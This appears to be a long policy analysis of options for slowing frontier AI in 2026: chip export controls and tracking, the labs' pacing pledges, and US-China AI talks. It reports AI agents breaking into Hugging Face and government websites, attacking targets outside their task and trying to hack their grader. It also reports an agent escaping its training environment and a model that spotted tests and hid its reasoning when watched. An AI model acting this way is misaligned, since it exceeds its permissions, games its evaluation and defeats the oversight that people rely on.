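The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Huawei will probably use up its supply this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

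These percentages matter for a race, but a halt depends on the absolute number of chips. Huawei's 2026 output would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. But the chips are hard to use, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, failed to complete a training run on them even with help from Huawei's engineers. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them.

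On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be half to about three-quarters of what Nvidia will ship this year. Controlling TSMC and ASML would then no longer be enough to limit the world's AI chip supply, and a coalition without China could not enforce a halt by refusing to sell. A coalition that included China could still inspect the factories, because few companies make China's advanced processors and memory.

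### Tracking where chips are

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering coded messages from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for government audits.

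Tracking would have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's much sooner. It does little about chips already smuggled, because their owners will not install the software. A smuggler can also disconnect a new chip, and the missing reply then shows that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone. Location data also doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or running one.

China would also have to accept tracking to support a treaty. It rejected the H20 on security grounds, so it is unlikely to let American software report from its data centers. The two countries would need a system that both could examine.

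### Whether controls help or hinder a later agreement

Some supporters of export controls want to keep computing power where friendly governments can supervise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests expanding the controls because verification is simpler when fewer countries and data center operators have to take part. Other supporters care mainly about the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei could not make half as much computing power as Nvidia by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold.

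Nvidia and AMD reply that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. In support of this view, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China. But a shortage of memory limits Huawei's production more than a lack of customers does, so removing Nvidia from the market can't raise Huawei's output much for now. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment keep that limit in place, while a ban on finished chips gives Chinese firms more reason to invest in overcoming it. Controls on equipment therefore probably matter more than controls on chips for preserving the option of a halt.

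The controls also have a political downside. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, he also asked Washington to stop selling chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as "technological hegemony", and that a Chinese commentator objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The controls may still give Washington something to trade in negotiations.

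A third view is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Huang wants the "American tech stack" to become the global standard, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended H200 sales on similar grounds. The chips waiting in Hong Kong are strong evidence against this view, since Beijing evidently sees the danger of dependence and is limiting it. Even if China did stay dependent, Washington would have less power over a halt than it seems, because cutting off sales would not stop the chips China already has.

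One advantage of licensed sales is that they leave records. Smuggling grew after the 2025 H20 ban, and at least $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in about three months. A hundred thousand registered chips in a large Chinese data center may be less of a threat to a later halt than twenty thousand that nobody can find. This is an argument for selling chips with tracking, though such sales would still speed up Chinese AI in the meantime.

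### What could still be undone

Rented computing power is the easiest part to reverse. The chips are in commercial data centers outside China, and the November rule requires their suppliers to keep records of who the customers are. If Beijing wanted to, it could fairly easily register the chips that China bought legally or made itself, because the largest buyers are well-known companies.

Barnett's rating of "difficult to reverse" seems right for smuggled chips. Selling them is legal in China, so the authorities could offer to register them without punishing anyone, and large clusters would be hard to hide from a government looking for them. Convincing Washington that the register was complete would be much harder. China's knowledge of how to make AI chips is permanent, although its factories will remain open to inspection.

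Waiting for the untracked chips to wear out would not work while training methods keep improving. Even if training efficiency only tripled each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to keep the danger they pose from growing.

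## The AI companies' slowdown pledges of 2026

The American companies that build frontier AI could slow its development without a treaty or an export rule, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they wanted to. By December OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back training runs or finished models for weeks or months, though both were still improving their models. Both were also asking for limits that would bind their rivals.

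### Promises that depended on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, revised in 2025, allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

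A conditional pledge can still be sincere. In a stag hunt, where slowing down pays only if the others do it too, such a pledge is a sensible offer. But a pledge that depends on every rival matching it is fragile, because a single holdout would release the company from its promise. If Anthropic had four rivals and each was 80% likely to match its pledge, independently of the others, the chance of all four matching it would be only 41%.

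Anthropic's older commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which names levels of capability that call for stronger precautions, including a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed this threshold, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that such policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models, and that companies now needed ways to make development itself safe.

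The employees' July letter asked only for the tools to pace automated AI research, not for a slowdown. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people eventually signed. Because the request was so limited, people could sign the letter without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed, which Zvi considers one of its strengths. For the same reason, OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without committing to anything.

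### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. In Amodei's account, a swarm of them attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

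In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed. On the same day the company reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown: the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He also proposed three steps.

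| Step | What would happen | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with roughly an employee's access check each company's safety practices and training methods | A decision by each company, or a law |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | An industry agreement and legal support from governments |
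| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones | Ways to verify compliance |

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is meant to let outsiders verify any later promise to slow down. That step does not slow AI development on its own. Amodei hoped the whole plan would gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability.

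Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He added that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a system will be safe, before major runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Like Amodei, he insisted that pacing did not mean stopping, as The Free Press Journal reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

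Trump called the idea a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, also objected, and commentators debated whether ordinary product liability would make companies careful enough. Amodei replied in November that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone would not ensure safety. China's government rejected the essay as well.

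### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). 80,000 Hours, apparently describing the same pause, says it lasted a few weeks and attributes it to the hacking skills of a new model, Astra. *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (Business Today) reports that OpenAI also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

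Astra could detect about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, he announced that Anthropic had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. It would wait longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

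Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to lengthen the period.

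Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its products still arrived on schedule. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November.

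### How many days the measures gain

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), comes from the group's model of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI takes over more and more AI research. The model projects when AI will reach certain milestones, and a policy's effect is the difference between the dates with and without it. The inputs are very uncertain, so the results are medians of wide distributions.

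The effect is so small mainly because the delay applies to one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the postponed run can presumably use what they discover. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues but says it makes up for only part of the lost time. These views are compatible because the next model may come out weeks late while more dangerous capabilities, several generations away, arrive almost on time.

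A waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats with each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The first two columns of results show Lifland's estimates for earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
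|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The figures may overstate the policy's effect. Lifland generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, and that Anthropic would keep its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff.

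Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hoped for. Postponing superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months after each new model, assuming the delay grows in proportion to the wait.

The companies are also slowing down from a much faster pace. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. If Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, it would have made about 12% less progress over a year, but that would still be almost 1.8 times the old rate.

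Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's first essay to proposing that a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50.

These estimates measure only postponement. A delay can also reduce risk depending on how the company uses the time, and Anthropic is spending part of it on security. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, fears that if a lab built very powerful AI and then held it back, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it (summarised in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). If he is right, better security now would make a longer pause safer later, which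 could be worth more than a few days' delay.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, and could be most of a company's lead over its nearest American rival. A company that slows down alone will therefore probably fall behind other American companies long before it falls behind China.

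If a law slowed all American companies equally, the only remaining competitive concern would be their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese developers save time by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American labs have already tested, and sometimes stealing secrets. They would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

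ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability requires several times more compute. If a step took ten times as much, a lab that gave up half its compute would lose only about 30% of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. This contradicts the common assumption that China would keep up its present pace and overtake the United States. The estimate is less reassuring for a long slowdown, because the slower American pace would no longer hold Chinese labs back once they had caught up.

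Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Even if companies used their whole lead to work on safety, they would gain perhaps a year. On this view, Amodei relies too much on domestic measures, since any longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measurement

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. At the first, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence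 than give up human control over the future.

OpenAI wants to set these limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word fragments that actually appear in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity takes little computation and doesn't require choosing a set of tasks. OpenAI considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ. The company would use it alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

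Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk in September that nobody can measure the frontier, and perplexity would certainly leave part of it out. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would let a company keep improving its models in ways that are harder to measure, much as a limit on training compute lets it run a finished model for longer.

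The larger gaps in OpenAI's proposal are political. Constantin notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Publishing perplexity scores helps a little, but a company could still conceal its best internal model.

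### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to develop AI more slowly could break this rule. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. That is true of the measures the companies have taken so far, because a company can pause its own training, publish its scores or let evaluators in without agreeing on anything with a rival. But a shared ceiling on capabilities, which OpenAI now wants, is much closer to what the law forbids.

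A waiting period required by law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a voluntary pact, but it is a weak reason to think that a slowdown is impossible, because Congress could remove the obstacle with a single statute.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's pretraining run and may not know when the run starts. Tech Trenches objects that the company also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Unlike the June pledge, which depended on what rivals did, the November delay depends on Anthropic's own judgement. That makes it easier for Anthropic to act, but no easier for anyone else to hold the company to its word.

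The timing has also aroused suspicion. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise the announcement caused. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, which listed safety measures among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, which is why even Tech Trenches believes the company really did postpone something.

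Embedded evaluators are Amodei's main answer to such doubts, and Anthropic has promised six METR staff members employee-like access. For METR's November report, four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a finding that alarmed many specialists. A company interested only in its image might have prevented its publication. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the finding is. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot send their supervisors away, while Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators get access only at the companies' discretion.

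Amodei agrees that no one should trust technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and lets the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. Lifland supports these measures. So does Zvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he doubts they would be very effective, because a company could technically comply with a reporting rule while hiding its real problems.

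### Why the companies will not stop

Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, for the reasons given earlier. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, since his answer would help distinguish his fear of China from his wish to keep building AI. Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can, and he wants them to pause research on better training methods until security and alignment have caught up.

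Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Washington would then try hard to negotiate an international deal. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Such a pause would have a definite purpose even if China did not follow at once, which answers part of Amodei's objection. The American lead over China would still limit how long the pause could last.

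Amodei promised to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible, but Zvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out in time. When OpenAI had its Astra model tested, the testers could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI treated their uncertainty as compatible with release. If Anthropic did the same, its promise would take effect only after clear evidence of danger, which tests might not produce if the model recognises them.

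## The US-China talks of 2026 and the search for a wider agreement

Any slowdown longer than the American lead over China would need China's consent. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. They agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. Neither seems to have proposed a limit on how capable AI may become.

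### What the Washington summit settled

In preparatory talks on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue about AI and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent also hoped to begin work on common protocols for the main dangers, such as agents that escape control and non-state hackers, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's managers and said AI labs could slow down at any time. The labs were complaining that none of them could risk doing so alone.

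Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but it is the first only under Trump. Biden administration officials discussed AI risks with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, though no second round followed.

After the summit, both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints. The main difference is that the White House text has "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese text has "AI". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" means fake. The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore covers AI in general, not specifically the far more powerful systems that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the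 American wording but kept its own.

Trump told reporters as the summit ended that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to open up American AI to a country that was behind. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at only six to seven months. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump also meant to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

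Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This sounds more cautious than Trump's remarks, but it commits China to very little. A government can endorse human control and still train larger models as fast as it can, as long as it believes it can control them.

The incident channel may prove useful. OpenAI's agents had broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that China was not under attack, and the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government would know how to do this. But the published texts don't define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether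 the term covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

Officials compared the channel to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. Less than two months later, the two governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so a hotline can come shortly before real limits. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened American and Soviet leaders, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

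### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent described a slightly larger agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange might matter more than the hotline for a later halt, since inspectors from two countries could hardly enforce a limit on dangerous models without similar ways of recognising them.

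The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi again asked for cooperation on AI risks and for human control. The next day in Washington, Bessent and Trump each announced that the two leaders had reached an agreement on AI.

Bessent told CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a similar understanding in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentions the new understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention military limits, as Centrum.cz's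 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Nobody has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

Even a precise version would do little to preserve the option of a halt, because it would restrict how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely clicked to accept it.

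Trump's announcement was the more surprising one. He said AI "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Eight weeks earlier, he had ruled out slowing AI development. In Shenzhen, days before the announcement, he had also said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control or stifle" it. A deal between two countries might not count as globalist regulation, but any guardrail strong enough to matter would control AI in a way he had said he opposed.

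The dialogue promised for November was scheduled for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and no result appears to be public yet. The two countries prepared for it in their trade talks, which Bessent and He also lead. This gives the AI dialogue access to senior officials who meet often, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt the dialogue.

### Why Washington wants to keep its lead

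The American case for racing rests partly on safety. Bessent says that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that a technological lead is the best defence against them. On this view, a slowdown would make Americans less safe even if it made American AI safer. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral halt but a much weaker one against a joint halt, which would also stop the Chinese models from improving, though attackers would still have the existing models.

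Confidence in the American lead in AI has mixed effects on diplomacy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks it makes Trump more willing to talk, because he does not feel he is negotiating from weakness. But Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. American officials who expected to stay ahead were just as reluctant to bargain in 1946.

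If the US lead disappeared, Trump might become more interested in a limit and Xi less. A bargain may be easiest to reach when neither side is sure who is ahead. Public estimates of the lead range from six months to Trump's possible two years, so there already seems to be a good deal of uncertainty, at least outside the White House.

### How Beijing reads the slowdown plan

Amodei paired his slowdown plan with requests that Washington tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, answered that the real aim was to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

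This reading is self-serving but not absurd. American companies already have most of the world's computing power. If both countries slowed down by the same proportion while the United States also cut off China's supply of chips, China would remain second, perhaps permanently. Amodei would reply that the controls make an American slowdown safe because they stop China from catching up in the meantime. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a better explanation of the plan would probably not win China over. Washington would have to offer something, such as supervised access to computing power or a limit that applied to the leading country first.

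American policy has since moved in the opposite direction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, China News Service reported. On 1 December the commerce ministry in Beijing called the chip and computing rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01.

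Chinese officials have nevertheless kept asking for more talks. According to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI and stop treating every issue as a matter of security. China risks little by asking, and talks might bring looser controls, so the requests show that Beijing wants to take part in talks but not that it would accept limits.

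Some prominent Chinese scientists appear to take the danger seriously. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of computer science's Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio in a statement from Beijing. They called for red lines, or things no AI system should ever be allowed to do. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Amodei has much the same fears. Even the Global Times editorial warned of a loss of control over AI, though it argued that excluding China would make this more likely.

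Foreign policy specialists who comment in Chinese media care more about keeping relations stable. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing welcomed the September agreements because working groups and crisis channels could outlast the two leaders' personal rapport. We cannot infer from any of this how much weight Xi gives to the scientists' warnings.

### Deals that need little trust

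Under one proposal, the two governments would postpone their disagreement about the risk and agree now on warning signs and the restrictions that would apply if any of them appeared. A warning sign might be a model that copies itself to outside servers, or AI research that speeds up beyond a certain rate. The restriction might be a pause in large training runs at monitored data centers.

Optimists can sign such an agreement too, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as danger but not on whether it will arise. Trump, who has called AI "almost completely good", should expect the halt never to take effect, so he would see little to lose by signing. Someone who expects disaster would see the same text as a halt that starts later.

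Making the brake work is harder. The developer is usually the first to see a warning sign, often in a model unknown outside the company, and the developer's government would have good reason to keep quiet if reporting the sign meant stopping. Anthropic kept releasing models after apparently crossing the AI research threshold in its own policy, and a government under a treaty could also keep going by arguing that the sign was ambiguous. The brake would therefore need inspectors and chip monitoring in place before a warning sign appeared, which makes it almost as demanding as the treaty it is meant to replace. It would also fail if the first clear sign were a model that no one could withdraw.

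A country could also threaten to restrict its rival's exports or access to essential goods unless the rival accepted limits on AI. In the two-state game with a 2% risk of catastrophe if one state races and 4% if both do, a state whose rival halts gets 0.8 by racing and 0.5 by halting. A trade penalty worth more than 0.3 would therefore make halting the better choice for that state.

Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and a state imposes it only if it has halted itself. Racing alone now yields 0.3, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and each state should halt if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. But trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. If they reduce its payoff by 0.2, the necessary confidence rises to about 71%.

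Recent experience suggests that trade pressure can quickly get both governments to negotiate. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. That autumn the two leaders agreed to a one-year deal that partly rolled back their trade and technology controls. In September 2026 they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, and plan to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of mostly non-sensitive goods in each direction.

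Yet each side has mostly used its leverage to make the other undo a recent action. No one has shown that tariffs can make a great power give up a technology it considers vital, and a truce that needs renewing after two months is a poor model for a halt that would have to last for years. China could also answer a threat over AI by cutting off rare earths again.

Washington may be using up the leverage that chip controls seem to offer. China is ordering few H200s, so the threat to withhold them is weak. Access to rented computing power abroad gave Washington more leverage, but it restricted that access in November, apparently without asking for anything in return. It could still offer to relax the rule as part of a deal, but bills now before Congress would limit a president's freedom to do so.

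### Calls for a global agreement

The best-known public deadline comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on ways to enforce the ban. With less than four weeks left, the closest the United States and China have come to such a red line is Bessent's unwritten understanding on military decisions.

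On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Even if every signatory kept its word, the call would not cover two of the five developers with the most computing power or any of the Chinese industry.

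China's main proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2025, saying it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies and is unlikely to accept one based in China. The proposal is also more about sharing AI than restraining it. Countries that want cheap access to good models would have more reason to join than to support a halt.

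Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September, according to Xinhua. This wins China support among countries that don't build frontier AI and don't want Washington to write the rules. But the Soviet Union's record in 1946 gives reason to doubt that China would let a UN body inspect its data centers.

### What middle powers could do

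Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies from the United States this month. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to adopt an AI pact at its Manchester summit in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico. His model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last presidency to coordinate financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. People close to the discussions speak of a "coalition of the willing", but few know what the pact would contain. Burnham will probably avoid the subject in Miami and begin with private talks, because he needs both Washington and Beijing.

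The comparison with Brown is only partly encouraging. In 2008 the banks had already failed and the American government wanted a coordinated response. Burnham would be asking for one before any comparable disaster has happened, and from an administration that opposes global rules.

In the two-state game, middle powers can make halting the better choice in every case by imposing a penalty of more than 0.3 on any state that races, whatever its rival does. Neither rival then has to trust the other. The rivals can't achieve this by threatening each other, because a country that is itself racing has no standing to punish another for doing so.

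Some of these countries also control things that both rivals need. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips. 聯合新聞網's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI* reports that on 25 November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. But American pressure keeps ASML from selling its newest machines to China, which shows how far Dutch chip policy depends on Washington. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. It's hard to imagine any of them withholding parts from American companies to enforce a halt that the American president opposed.

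Middle powers could more realistically prepare for an agreement by drafting a treaty text, testing ways to monitor chips in their own data centers, and training inspectors whom both sides might accept. Australia, whose government portal OpenAI's agents broke into, could ask to join the incident channel or ask for a wider version of it. Governments adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident, so a modest agreement of this kind need not take long.

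### Deadlines and results

| Effort | Date set | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | End of 2026 | No agreement on enforceable red lines |
| US-China AI dialogue | November 2026 | Meeting planned for 27 November, no published result |
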